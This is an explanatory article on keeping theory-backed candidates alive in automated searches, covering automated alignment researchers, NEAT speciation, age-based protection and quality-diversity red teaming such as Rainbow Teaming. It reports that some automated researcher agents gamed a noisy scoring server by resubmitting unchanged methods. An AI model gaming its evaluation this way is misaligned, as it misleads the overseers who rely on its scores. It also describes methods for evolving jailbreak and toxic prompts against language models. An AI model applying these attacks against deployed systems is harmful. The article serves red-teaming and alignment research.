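# Protecting theory-motivated candidates in automated alignment search

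## How an early ranking can lose a well-argued candidate

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. By 2026 researchers had begun handing parts of that work to AI agents. An automated alignment researcher, or AAR, is an agent that proposes alignment methods, runs the experiments and iterates on the results. Other automated searches look for explanations of a model's internal workings, prompts that defeat its safety training, or a reward that would explain a system's behaviour. A candidate is anything that any of these searches proposes and scores.

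These searches produce far more candidates than anyone can test well. Implementing and checking an idea takes a lot of resources, as *AIM* (2026), a paper on idea management for research agents, points out, so an agent on a fixed budget has to decide which ideas to explore first. It usually decides by empirical fit, meaning how well a candidate scores on the data or benchmark used for ranking. Some candidates are also supported by theory or expert judgment before any results are in. Such a prior-motivated candidate can score poorly at first and be dropped before it has had a fair test. Researchers in evolutionary computation, in statistics and lately in work with AARs have tried several ways to prevent this, but keeping a place for one candidate always takes a place from another.

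### Propose, score, rank, discard

Automated searches commonly run in a loop, which *EvoMaestro* (2026) describes for searches that evolve computer programs. The system picks one or more existing programs as parents, a language model edits or combines them, and an evaluation function runs and scores the new program. The cycle repeats until the time runs out or the score reaches a target. The system picks high-scoring programs as parents more often. A search's selection pressure is how strongly it concentrates later trials on the current top-scoring candidates. High selection pressure improves good candidates quickly but also makes early scores matter more.

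In alignment work, the candidate may be an explanation. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that explains features, which are recurring patterns in a language model's internal activity. For each rival explanation, the agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It scores the explanation on seven measures, ranks it against its rivals, filters out the clearly inferior ones and proposes revisions. The agent first explained one feature as responding to talk of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, but the feature responded mainly to informal French. The revised explanations all mentioned French, and the original ranked last of five.

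A candidate may also be a hypothesis about a reward. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) had a language model write reward functions as short programs from examples of expert behaviour. A program's fitness, f, measures how well it gives high values to the situations in the expert's record and low values to others. The search draws each parent with probability proportional to exp(f), so a program one unit less fit is about 2.7 times less likely to be chosen for revision. After each round, the search keeps only a fixed number of the fittest programs.

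Attacks can compete in the same way even when nobody keeps a list of them. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained one language model to write prompts that make another comply with harmful requests, and rewarded it only for success. This kind of training makes unsuccessful types of attack rarer without removing them outright. After 24 updates in each of three runs, the attacks retained 61 to 63% of their original variety, while the success rate had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. Tava did not test another reward for comparison, so the runs can't isolate what reduced the variety.

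Anthropic's AAR work applied automated search to training methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine parallel agents the problem of training a strong model when only a weaker model can supply the labels. The agents proposed methods, trained the model and submitted its predictions to a server, which returned a score where 0 means no better than the weak teacher and 1 means as good as training on the correct labels. The agents built on one another's findings.

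### Why a good candidate may score badly

Measurement noise is one reason an early ranking can lose a well-argued candidate. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the variance of a model's benchmark score into data variance, which comes from the particular questions in the test, and prediction variance, which comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. A search over training methods adds a third source, because training the same way twice produces two different models. In the experiments behind *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), repeating one recipe with new random seeds moved scores about twice as much as the usual error bar of ±3.4 percentage points. A method that scores three points below another in a single run may therefore be just as good.

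How much this matters depends on how far apart the candidates are. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) checked how often a ranking of small models, each trained on a different body of text, matched the ranking of larger models trained on the same texts. The ratio of the spread between models to the noise within a training run predicted this agreement with a correlation of 0.79 across benchmarks, while neither quantity predicted it well alone.

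Noise also raises the scores of some weak candidates, which then take places that stronger ones could have filled. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, note that their best AAR method looks better than it is because it was chosen for having the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. If all 150 methods were equally good, the highest score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise above the true score. Some of their agents exploited this by resubmitting an unchanged method for another chance at a high score. This accounts for 26 of the 39 cases of cheating the team confirmed among 1,601 methods.

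A candidate may also need tuning or development before its potential is clear. There is good evidence for this, though it comes from ordinary model training. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared algorithms for updating a model's weights. Adjusting only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made the standard algorithm up to twice as fast on a small model, a gain as large as many newer algorithms had claimed over it. In this case the standard algorithm was the poorly tuned one, so poor tuning can make a new idea look better as easily as worse. The ranking of algorithms could also reverse during training. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) reports a similar test for DPO, a method that trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. At two model sizes, the setting that led about a fifth of the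 way through a run was also the best at the end. At a third size, the eventual best setting first took the lead about 70% of the way through.

Wen and colleagues at Anthropic describe how an automated search could lose a well-argued candidate. An idea might fail because the gradients, the signals that drive each training update, grow out of control. An evolutionary search that uses only the final score might then abandon the whole direction, while an agent that reads the training logs could fix the settings and run it again. The team drew this lesson from development runs and did not validate it at full scale, but the mechanism is plausible enough.

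Code quality also matters, because a search evaluates an idea by scoring a program that implements it. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared winning programs with fresh implementations of the same ideas on 31 classification tasks. The winning programs scored about 0.4 accuracy points higher because of their code rather than the ideas. The effect was small, and in one analysis nearly all of it came from a single task.

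More runs and better tuning don't help when the score measures the wrong thing. A proxy score is a quick or indirect measurement that stands in for the quality that matters. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied common automatic scores for feature explanations to trained models and to models with random weights, which have learned nothing. In many settings the scores were similar. An explanation may therefore score only slightly higher for capturing something the model has learned. In the weak-to-strong study, AARs found that the most frequent answer to a maths problem was often correct, so a method could score well on these problems without using the weak teacher's labels. Methods that do use the labels then have to compete with this shortcut. The usual safeguard is a held-out test, which the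 search never optimises or selects on, but it comes too late for candidates already removed because of their proxy scores.

A well-argued candidate may also score badly because its theory is false, and from the outside this case looks the same as the others. When Wen and colleagues gave their agents a large pool of specific ideas generated in advance, the agents did much worse. This was partly because many ideas that sounded principled didn't work, and committing to them used up computing time that the agents would otherwise have redirected. In medicine, by contrast, researchers gave up a hypothesis that later proved right, that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021) suggests they did so even before the 1954 study that is usually blamed. A rule that protected this hypothesis would also have protected many wrong ones.

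### What one reserved place costs

Suppose a search scores 81 candidates and keeps the top 27. Eighty are ordinary candidates whose scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other is a prior-motivated candidate whose score has the same spread but averages −0.5. Since a third survive, the cutoff is about 0.43. The prior-motivated candidate must score 0.93 above its own average to pass, which has about an 18% chance of happening, compared with 33% for an ordinary candidate. A handicap of half a standard deviation, which a bad learning rate could easily cause, therefore nearly halves the candidate's chance of surviving. Some searches repeat the cut, from 27 to 9 and then to 3, and the candidate faces the same problem each time.

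Reserving one of the 27 places for the well-argued candidate guarantees that it survives. It would have made the cut anyway in 18% of cases. In the other 82%, it replaces the ordinary candidate that came 27th.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, worked out when such a swap pays. Their subject was hiring, and in particular the Rooney Rule, an American football league's requirement that teams interview at least one minority candidate for a head coach's job. The condition carries over directly. Write F for the true value of the favoured candidate and M for the true value of the one it displaces. The reserved place is worth its price when

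E[F | missed the cut] > E[M | came 27th]

The favoured candidate must have the higher expected value even after its failure to make the cut is counted against it. People tend to forget this adjustment, but a low score is some evidence of low quality even when there is a good explanation for it.

Let r be the share of the variance in scores that reflects real quality, with noise making up the rest. Let m be the favoured candidate's average true quality according to theory, where ordinary candidates average 0. Assume that a fixed handicap, such as poor tuning, accounts for the gap between m and the favoured candidate's average score of −0.5. The candidate in 27th place scored about 0.43, so its expected quality after allowing for noise is 0.43r. The favoured candidate's expected quality, given that it missed the cut, is m − 0.31r. Swapping it for the candidate in 27th place therefore raises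 expected quality when m is greater than about 0.74r.

If half the variance is noise, a candidate needs a theoretically predicted advantage of about 0.37 standard deviations to justify the place. If the scores are nearly all noise, almost any predicted advantage is enough. But a candidate that is only as good as the average one, with m at 0, never justifies the place, even though its score understates its quality. If the theory is false and the low score is accurate, m is −0.5 and giving the candidate the place is a loss.

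Kleinberg and Raghavan likewise found that the rule can raise or lower the expected quality of the finalists, depending on the size of the bias, the number of minority applicants, the distribution of talent and the number of places. They assumed that talent has the same distribution in both groups, which is a sensible starting point for people but an unjustified one for theories. Their committee also wants the highest total quality among its finalists, whereas the goal of an automated search is often only the single best result at the end. In that case F and M should stand for how much each candidate raises the expected quality of that best result, which favours a long shot over a safe but mediocre candidate.

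### Quotas, diversity rules and prior weights

The reserved place is a quota, which is a fixed share of places or trials for a class of candidates, whatever their current rank. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias* (2020) formally defines the rule as choosing the set of k finalists with the highest total score among all sets that contain at least ℓ members of the class. Here k is 27 and ℓ is 1. If ten of the candidates had a theory behind them, the guaranteed place would go to whichever of the ten scored best, and the other nine would compete for the remaining places as usual.

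A diversity rule keeps candidates that differ from the others, whether or not theory supports them. Suppose the search sorts the 81 candidates by mechanism into 27 groups of three and keeps the best of each group. If the favoured candidate shares its group with two ordinary ones, it beats both about 21% of the time, only slightly above its 18% chance of being kept without the rule. If its mechanism is unique and it has a group to itself, the rule keeps it, along with every other candidate that has a unique mechanism, including those that nobody has an argument for.

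A prior weight is a number that represents belief in a candidate before testing, and the search combines it with the candidate's score. The simplest version is a bonus added to the score. A bonus of 0.5 cancels the favoured candidate's handicap and raises its chance of survival to the ordinary 33%. A bonus of 0.93 raises the chance to 50%, and reaching 90% would take about 2.2, at which point the theory would affect survival more than the score does. Unlike a quota, a bonus still allows a very low score to eliminate the candidate. The size of the bonus is hard to choose, since an overconfident expert will choose a large one.

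### Entry, trials and survival

A search can protect a candidate's entry, its number of trials, or its survival, and these are easy to confuse. A candidate enters the search when it is proposed and scored. Its trials are the runs, revisions and rounds of tuning it receives. It survives if it stays in the pool after a cut. In GRACE, the language model's first batch of programs determines entry, the random draw of parents determines the number of trials, and the limit on pool size determines survival. Wen and colleagues protected entry by assigning a research direction to each of their agents, but what happened to an idea afterwards still depended on its results.

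*Lineage-Aware Search Control for LLM-Based Evolutionary Factor Mining* (2026) describes a search that first picks a line of descent and then a parent within that line, so that one successful family doesn't take over early. A separate archive keeps the best finds for the final choice. A candidate can therefore stay in the archive even if it never has another descendant.

The kind of protection that helps depends on why the candidate scored low. If all the spread in the favoured candidate's score is measurement noise around its average of −0.5, averaging four runs halves the noise but lowers its chance of survival from 18% to about 3%, because the score that looked unlucky was accurate for an untuned method. If the extra runs are used for tuning instead and raise the average to +0.5, a single new score clears the cut 53% of the time. Reserving a place for the candidate without further trials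 only postpones the problem to the next round. If the proxy is at fault, neither repeating the runs nor tuning on the same proxy helps, and the candidate has to survive until someone runs a better test.

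## NEAT: making new network structures compete only with similar ones

Researchers in evolutionary computation encountered the problem of badly tuned new candidates decades ago. Their searches produce each new generation by making random changes, called mutations, to the better candidates. *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2002) applied this approach to neural networks with a method called NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies).

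NEAT evolves a network's structure as well as its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection. It starts with networks whose inputs connect directly to their outputs. Structural mutations then add a connection with a random weight or split an existing connection by putting a new neuron in the middle.

Adding a connection or a neuron usually makes the network worse at first. A new connection's random weight disturbs a network that was working, and a new neuron changes what the network computes. NEAT limits the damage from a new neuron by giving its incoming connection a weight of 1 and its outgoing connection the weight of the connection it replaced, but fitness still tends to fall until further mutations tune the surrounding weights. Smaller networks also improve faster because they have fewer weights to tune. Stanley and Miikkulainen therefore thought a newly enlarged network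 competing with the whole population was unlikely to last more than one generation, even if the task eventually required its structure.

### Sorting networks into species

Their solution was speciation, which divides the population into groups of similar networks, called species, so that each network competes mainly with others like it. To compare two networks, NEAT has to know which parts correspond. It stores each connection as a gene and numbers new genes in order of appearance. Offspring inherit the numbers, so two genes with the same number have the same origin. An unmatched gene is "excess" if its number is higher than any in the other network, and "disjoint" otherwise. The compatibility distance between two networks is

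δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W

Here E is the number of excess genes, D is the number of disjoint genes, and W is the average difference in weight between matching genes. N is the number of genes in the larger network, though it can be set to 1 when both networks have fewer than 20. The coefficients c₁, c₂ and c₃ set the importance of each term. In most of the experiments they were 1.0, 1.0 and 0.4.

NEAT represents each species by a random member from the previous generation. In every generation, it assigns each network to the first species on its list whose representative is within a threshold distance, usually 3.0. If no representative is that close, NEAT creates a new species for the network.

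At these settings, a single mutation may not be enough to start a new species. Suppose N is 1 and a mutation adds one neuron to a small network. This adds two genes and leaves the other weights unchanged, so the network is only 2.0 away from its parent and may well stay in the parent's species. Another new connection and an average weight difference of 0.5 would bring the distance to 3.2, but the network has to survive until then without a species of its own. In the one run that Stanley and Miikkulainen plotted, the original species was the only one until the fifth generation.

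### Sharing fitness and allotting offspring

Separate species would help little if the largest one still produced nearly all the offspring. NEAT prevents this with fitness sharing, which divides each network's fitness by the number of networks in its species. It then allots offspring to each species in proportion to the sum of its networks' adjusted fitnesses. That sum equals the species' average fitness, so a species doesn't get more offspring just for being large.

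Suppose a population of 150 contains a well-tuned species A and a small species B whose members have a new structure and score half as well as A's.

| | Species A | Species B |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 140 | 10 |
| Average fitness | 60 | 30 |
| Total fitness | 8,400 | 300 |
| Offspring without sharing | 145 | 5 |
| Total adjusted fitness | 60 | 30 |
| Offspring with sharing | 100 | 50 |

Without sharing, B would shrink by about half in each generation. With sharing, it grows fivefold, and the extra offspring are mostly attempts to tune the new structure. If tuning raises B's average to 60, the two species get 75 offspring each. If B never improves, it still takes a third of the population, which leaves fewer trials for A.

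Selection pressure remains strong inside each species, because NEAT removes the worst members before the rest reproduce. NEAT also stops a species from reproducing if its best fitness doesn't improve for 15 generations. If the fitness of the whole population doesn't improve for more than 20 generations, only the top two species may reproduce. The 15-generation limit depends on progress rather than rank, so a species that is behind but still improving can keep reproducing.

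### The test without speciation

To test what speciation contributed, Stanley and Miikkulainen ran NEAT without it. The task was to push a cart back and forth so that two poles hinged to it, one a metre long and the other 10 centimetres, stayed up for 30 simulated minutes. The network received the positions and velocities of the cart and poles as inputs. Full NEAT succeeded in all 120 runs, after evaluating 3,600 networks on average. Without speciation, 5 of 20 runs found no solution within 1,000 generations. The other 15 evaluated 25,600 networks on average, about seven times as many as full NEAT.

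Without speciation, the population settled within 10 generations on whichever structure happened to do best at the start. These structures had about five hidden neurons on average. Smaller networks would have been quicker to tune, but that speed gave them no advantage while the weights were still random, so they disappeared.

However, the comparison changes two things at once. Stanley and Miikkulainen argued that no new structure would survive without speciation, so they had to start this version from a random mix of structures instead of minimal networks. They also ran a version that kept speciation but started from random structures, which needed 23,033 evaluations and failed in 1 of 20 runs. Removing speciation from that version increased evaluations by only 11% and led to four more failures, and with so few runs the difference could be chance. Most of the slowdown seems to come from the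 random start. Speciation may still be indirectly responsible for NEAT's advantage, if a search can't grow networks from a minimal start without it, but they reported no run that tested this.

The plotted run also shows the downside of protection. The species that solved the task was 11 generations old and contained 38 of the 150 networks. The other three-quarters of the final generation belonged to other species, most of which had fallen well behind.

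### Protection by age or recent change

While NEAT protects networks that are different, some later methods protect candidates that are new, and they define "new" in different ways. Hornby (2006), in *ALPS*, measured how long a candidate's genetic material had been evolving. A randomly generated candidate has age 0, and an offspring is one generation older than its oldest parent. Hornby divided the population into ten layers with rising age limits and restricted competition and breeding to neighbouring layers. Every 20 generations, new random candidates replaced the whole bottom layer. A candidate that outgrows its layer's age limit loses its protection and has to beat at least one member of the next layer to get a place there.

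Hornby tested this on the design of a spacecraft antenna, with 20 trials of 10 million evaluations each. The age-layered algorithm's average final score, where lower is better, was 28.7, against 153.1 for a standard evolutionary algorithm. Restarting the standard algorithm 100 times within the same budget and keeping the best result gave 47.6, so fresh starts explain much of the gain but not all of it. A method that also added random newcomers but separated candidates by fitness instead of age scored 148.0, because the newcomers' descendants couldn't outcompete established candidates in the higher layers. After the first 100,000 evaluations, the standard, fitness-layered and age-layered algorithms had performed about equally well, so a search that short would have missed the benefit.

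Hornby's rule doesn't protect a new variation on an old candidate, because offspring inherit their parents' age. *Scalable Co-Optimization of Morphology and Control in Embodied Machines* (Cheney, Bongard and colleagues, 2017) addresses this case for simulated soft robots whose bodies and controllers evolve together. Longer legs might let a robot walk faster, but a controller tuned for short legs won't push them hard enough, so an ordinary search would discard the new body. The paper's algorithm resets a robot's age to zero whenever its body changes, and removes a robot only when another one performs better and changed its body more recently. The protection has no fixed length, because the right length depends on the kind of robot and the task, and finding it each time would take too much computation.

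Over 30 runs, the best robots travelled an average of 32.0 voxels (the small cubes that make up their bodies) when new bodies were protected, and 21.7 without protection. New bodies that started out worse than their parents later overtook them about 77 times per run with protection and 1.4 times without it. Protecting new controllers instead gave an average of 22.0 voxels, which was not a significant improvement over no protection. This result makes it unlikely that the gain came merely from a more varied population, and it means the designer has to know which changes need time.

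The size of change that counts as new also matters. In a harder version of the task with larger robots, Cheney and colleagues found that robots travelled 31.3 voxels when only changes to more than 20% of the body reset the age, 17.2 when any change did, and 13.9 without protection. If trivial edits renew the protection, candidates with nothing new to tune can receive it.

*Deep Innovation Protection* (Risi and Stanley, 2020) used a similar reset for game-playing agents made of three connected networks, for vision, memory and control. A change to vision or memory sets the agent's age to zero, which gives the controller time to adapt. The search favours both high reward and low age, so an agent needs a higher reward to survive as it gets older. In a game about dodging fireballs, where 750 points counts as solving the game, the method averaged 824 points over ten runs, with a standard deviation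 of 492. The unprotected search failed to solve it. Giving agents random ages also helped, but less, which suggests that some of the benefit came from diversity alone. In a simpler car-racing game, protection made no difference.

It's hard to tell from such results how many good candidates these methods still lose, because nobody knows the true value of a discarded one. To estimate how good each body could become, Mertan and Cheney (2025), in *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential*, trained controllers for all 1,305,840 viable bodies in a small design space. They then ran three kinds of search 100 times each. The search that protected new bodies found a near-optimal body, one in the top 30% of the fitness range, in 13 runs. The search that protected bodies by age since random creation succeeded in 17, and the search that kept the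 best body of each type succeeded in 22.

All three searches regularly undervalued newly changed bodies and eliminated promising ones. Early in training, the ranking among the best bodies was unrelated to their final ranking. Mertan and Cheney suggest that bodies chosen almost at random at this stage received more tuning and then beat better bodies that appeared later. When they gave a search the estimated true values, it consistently found near-optimal bodies with less computing. The problem was therefore judging the bodies rather than finding them. Their version of the protection reset the age after every one-voxel change, which they say may explain why it did worse than in the original study. They also didn't run an unprotected search, so the results show that protection was insufficient but don't show that it was useless.

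### Speciation applied to prompts

Researchers have since applied speciation to red teaming, which means attacking a model to find its failures. *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (Shelar and Desell, 2026, presented at the evolutionary computation conference GECCO) adds speciation to an existing search for prompts that draw toxic responses. One language model writes the prompts and another responds. An automatic classifier scores the toxicity of each response from 0 to 1, and this score is the prompt's fitness.

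The distance between two prompts is a weighted sum, with 70% of the weight on difference in meaning and 30% on difference in how the classifier scores the responses. A prompt within 0.25 of a species' best member can join that species. Other prompts go into a reserve pool, where five or more similar ones can form a new species. NEAT has no such pool, which was added to give isolated prompts time for similar ones to appear. A limit of 25 prompts per species replaces fitness sharing. If a species supplies parents for seven generations without improving its best score, the search freezes it, keeping its prompts but no longer using them as parents.

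In five runs per method, the highest toxicity was 0.73 with speciation and 0.47 without. The median among the ten highest-scoring prompts was 0.66 with speciation and 0.45 without. The prompts also covered more topics with speciation, and each run produced between 12 and 28 species. Both methods ran for the same number of generations but may not have tested the same number of prompts.

The advantage in peak toxicity didn't hold up in a larger comparison. In *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) gave each method seven runs of about 1,000 evaluations. The search with speciation had the lowest median peak, although the differences in peak weren't statistically significant. Its best score so far was significantly lower over the course of the run. It found more separate clusters of toxic prompts than RainbowPlus, a method that keeps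 an archive of predefined attack types, but RainbowPlus covered a wider range of meanings. Shelar and Desell think 1,000 evaluations may be too few for species to mature, which is plausible given Hornby's results. So far, the evidence supports using speciation to find several kinds of failure, but not to find the worst one faster.

### Theory-backed candidates that are neither new nor different

None of these rules depends on the argument for a candidate. Suppose an AAR adds one theoretically motivated term to the leading training method. Most measures of distance would place the result in the leader's species, where it would compete with many well-tuned variants of the leader, so speciation would not protect it. An age rule could help if it counted the new term as a major change, but then it would also protect arbitrary changes of the same size. It would not help a well-argued method that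 has been in the search from the start.

A theory-backed candidate with an unusual mechanism does benefit, but less so as the number of other unusual candidates grows. If the example with species A and B had ten new species averaging 30 instead of one, each new species would get 12 or 13 offspring rather than 50. NEAT would also stop the theory-backed species from reproducing after 15 generations without progress, no matter how good the argument for it was.

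## Rainbow Teaming: reserving a place for each kind of attack

In NEAT, species form during the search. Researchers can instead list beforehand the kinds of candidate they care about and keep a place for each. In AI safety, this approach is common in automated red teaming, where researchers call the model under attack the target.

A search that keeps only the most successful attacks tends to return many versions of one attack. A reworded copy of a successful prompt will probably succeed too, while the first attempt at a new kind of attack will probably fail, so the search keeps the copies. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, saw this in a version of their search that had merged nearly all its grouped prompts into one species. Among the prompts left outside any species, 70 scored at least 0.9 out of 1. These covered only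 seven topics, and 34 of them descended from the same starting prompt, out of 50.

Training an attacker model has a similar effect. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sorted attacks by type of harm and style of attack. A fine-tuned attacker covered 60 to 73% of the possible combinations, depending on the target. Attackers trained further with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards success, covered 58 to 66%. The drop is modest, but in the same direction as the loss of variety in Tava's runs.

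### One place per cell

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) builds on MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that Mouret and Clune published in 2015. MAP-Elites uses a fitness function to score each candidate and a descriptor function to give its position on a few chosen features. Researchers divide the range of each feature into intervals or categories, which produces a grid of cells called the archive. In each round, the algorithm picks a stored candidate at random, alters it, and computes the new candidate's fitness and cell. It stores the new candidate if that cell is empty or holds a less fit candidate, so candidates compete for a place only within the same cell.

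In Rainbow Teaming the candidates are prompts. The main experiments used ten risk categories, such as fraud, and ten attack styles, such as role play, which makes 100 cells. Each round has five steps:

1. The search draws a parent from the archive, with every stored prompt equally likely, and chooses a target cell, favouring cells whose current prompt scores low.
2. A language model rewrites the parent twice, first to fit the target cell's risk category and then to fit its attack style.
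3. The search discards the result if its wording is too close to the parent's. This removes about 24% of the rewritten prompts.
4. The target model answers the new prompt. If the cell is empty, the search stores the prompt, however harmless the answer.
5. If the cell is occupied, a judge model compares the answers to the old and new prompts several times, in both orders. The search keeps the prompt whose answer the judge more often picks as the more unsafe.

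Suppose a small archive has two risk categories and three attack styles, and a score from 0 to 1 replaces the judge's comparison.

| | Style A | Style B | Style C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Discrimination | 0.6 | empty | 0.5 |

The search stores a new attack that scores 0.2 if it is a discrimination attack in style B, but rejects it if it is a fraud attack in style A, because the stored attack of that kind scores 0.9. The search also rejects a fraud attack in style A that scores 0.85, although it scores higher than all but one of the stored attacks. A search that kept the best five attacks of any kind would accept the attack that scores 0.85 and reject the one that scores 0.2.

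The weak attack also gets more trials than it would in an ordinary search. It is as likely to become a parent as the attack that scores 0.9, and its cell is more likely to be the target. Samvelyan and colleagues choose target cells with probability proportional to exp(−F/0.1), where F is the score of the cell's current prompt. (Their pseudocode omits the minus sign, but the intention is clear from the text.) The search is therefore about 1,100 times as likely to target the cell with 0.2 as the cell with 0.9.

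This protection applies to the cell, not the attack in it. A routine attack that scores 0.3 will replace the weak attack in that cell, even if the weak attack was a clumsy first version of a good idea.

### The first experiments

Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search three times against each of four small models from 2023 and 2024, with 2,000 rounds per run. GPT-4, which played no part in the search, judged about 92% of the final prompts successful against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The success rate was also at least 90% against the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2-chat.

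Rainbow Teaming had a higher success rate than two simpler methods. One wrote each prompt from scratch, and the other only improved prompts within their own cells. Attacks in one cell therefore seem to be useful starting points for others. In a separate test, the search looked for trivia questions that a model would get wrong and filled 97% of the cells, compared with 90% when it wrote every question from scratch. In this test, the search kept a failed question only if its cell was empty, so that later questions could build on it.

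Two further tests show how such a search can go wrong. Removing the filter on wording raised the success rate from 92% to 99%, but it also raised a measure of overlap among the prompts from 0.42 to 0.79, because the search reused effective prompts in many cells. A full grid can therefore still contain mostly one attack. This can happen more easily because the search chooses the cell before it writes the prompt, and no classifier checks that the prompt belongs there. In the other test, the team replaced the judge's comparisons with a numerical score from a safety classifier. Success rates rose according to that classifier but fell according to GPT-4, so the search had exploited the classifier's score, which was only a proxy for success.

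### Later versions

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) lets a cell hold any number of prompts. Against one target, the archive grew to about 10,400 prompts, where Rainbow Teaming would have kept 100. When only the best prompt in each cell was counted, success rates ranged from 66 to 97% across four models and six sets of starting prompts. The paper's own run of Rainbow Teaming reached 3 to 64%, far below the original results. That run used different targets, half as many rounds and a much smaller model for rewriting prompts than the original, so the comparison may understate what Rainbow Teaming can do.

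RainbowPlus also drops the protection for weak attacks. It stores a prompt only if a judge model estimates a probability above 0.6 that the answer is unsafe. In the small archive above, it would reject the attack that scores 0.2 and leave its cell empty.

Wang and colleagues train several attacker models and assign each one a share of the attack styles. During training, they reassign the styles according to what each attacker produces most. An attacker's reward for a prompt x, given an assigned risk category c and style s, is

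r(c, s, x) = E[p(c | x, y) · p(s | x) · r(x, y)]

Here y is the target's answer, r(x, y) is how harmful it is, and the other two terms are the probabilities that the attack has the assigned category and style. Suppose the style probability is 0.9. An attack that gets a very harmful answer (0.9) but probably belongs to another category (0.1) earns about 0.08, while one that gets a moderately harmful answer (0.5) and probably belongs to the assigned category (0.9) earns about 0.4. The method also stores past attacks separately for each cell, so that successful kinds can't crowd the others out of the training data.

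Against three target models, these attackers covered 97 to 99% of the cells. GFlowNets, an existing training method that also aims for variety, covered 75 to 81%. The attackers' total harmfulness score across the archive was also higher, at 95 to 130 compared with 73 to 97 for GFlowNets. In a simpler test, both the cell-specific reward and the separate storage improved the results.

Mitra (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, classified attacks by strategy, text encoding and length, with six values for each. The search filled only 36 of the 216 cells, and the number stopped growing after about 20 generations. The best attack scored 1.0 against a coding model with no dedicated safety training, 0.8 against GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 0.4, meaning an ambiguous answer, against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Since Claude's answers scored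 0.4 for every strategy, selection had almost no basis for favoring one attack over another. The scores are rough because they came from a check for common refusal phrases that misjudged about 12% of a sample.

### Theory enters through the axes

People chose the axes in all of these searches, mostly from failures they already knew about. Rainbow Teaming's risk categories extend an existing safety taxonomy, and Mitra's strategies come from published attacks. Samvelyan and colleagues and Dang and colleagues both list the hand-chosen axes as a limitation. But choosing axes by hand can also help a well-argued candidate, because anyone who can say what kind of failure a theory predicts can define a cell for it.

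Suppose a theory predicts that a model will gradually stop respecting human oversight during long tasks. None of Rainbow Teaming's ten risk categories covers this. A prompt that tests the prediction would have to go in the closest existing row, where it might compete with a cybercrime attack. Adding a row for loss of oversight gives the prediction ten places, one for each attack style. *CART* (2026) describes a similar red-teaming system. Its grid crosses types of risk with nine model capabilities and shows which combinations nobody has tested. Its developers also wrote test cases for predicted failures, including goal drift and the erosion of oversight.

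A new row isn't enough if the judge selects for the wrong thing. Rainbow Teaming's judge compares two answers and picks the more harmful one, whatever the row is for. A subtle lapse in respect for oversight would probably lose its place to a cruder harmful answer, even in the row meant for it. The reward that Wang and colleagues use would handle this better if a classifier can recognise the predicted failure. So the theory has to include a way to recognise the failure as well as a name for it.

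Rows based on known failures also become less useful as developers fix those failures. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red teamers, reports that defence teams who know a taxonomy often strengthen their systems against it in advance, which makes attacks from its categories less effective. Samvelyan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-chat 7B on prompts from 12 archives, and the success rate of prompts from three other archives fell from 92% to 0.3%. A new search over the same grid still reached a 39% success rate, so the model was far from safe, but a team that only reused old attacks would hardly have noticed.

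Grouping attacks automatically by similarity avoids hand-chosen axes, but someone still has to choose the measure of similarity. Shelar and Desell tried two measures on the same 3,139 prompts. With one, 1.7% of the grouped prompts were in a species mainly about another topic, compared with 81% for the other, which is based on whether two prompts imply each other. In every version of the search, the best prompts became less varied over time, and having more species didn't reliably slow this. Neither measure would keep a place for a predicted failure unless prompts that test it happened to look different from the rest.

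### Whether the cells fill with failures

Each new axis multiplies the number of cells. A yes-or-no axis would double Rainbow Teaming's grid to 200 cells, and one with ten values would make it 1,000. On a fixed budget, each cell then gets fewer trials, and the archive may fill with attacks that don't work.

In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) searched a 625-cell grid that sorted prompts by how indirect they were and how much authority they claimed. Each search used 15,000 queries, an average of 24 per cell. The table counts an attack as effective if its harm score is above 0.5.

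| Target | Cells filled | Cells with an effective attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 |

The fullest archive, for GPT-5-Mini, contained no effective attacks. None of the other methods that Munshi and colleagues tried on that model scored above 0.5 either, so the grid probably wasn't the cause. Even so, the number of filled cells is clearly a poor measure of success. On GPT-OSS-20B, a method that refines prompts towards one goal at a time filled 395 cells, far more than MAP-Elites, but found effective attacks in only 73.

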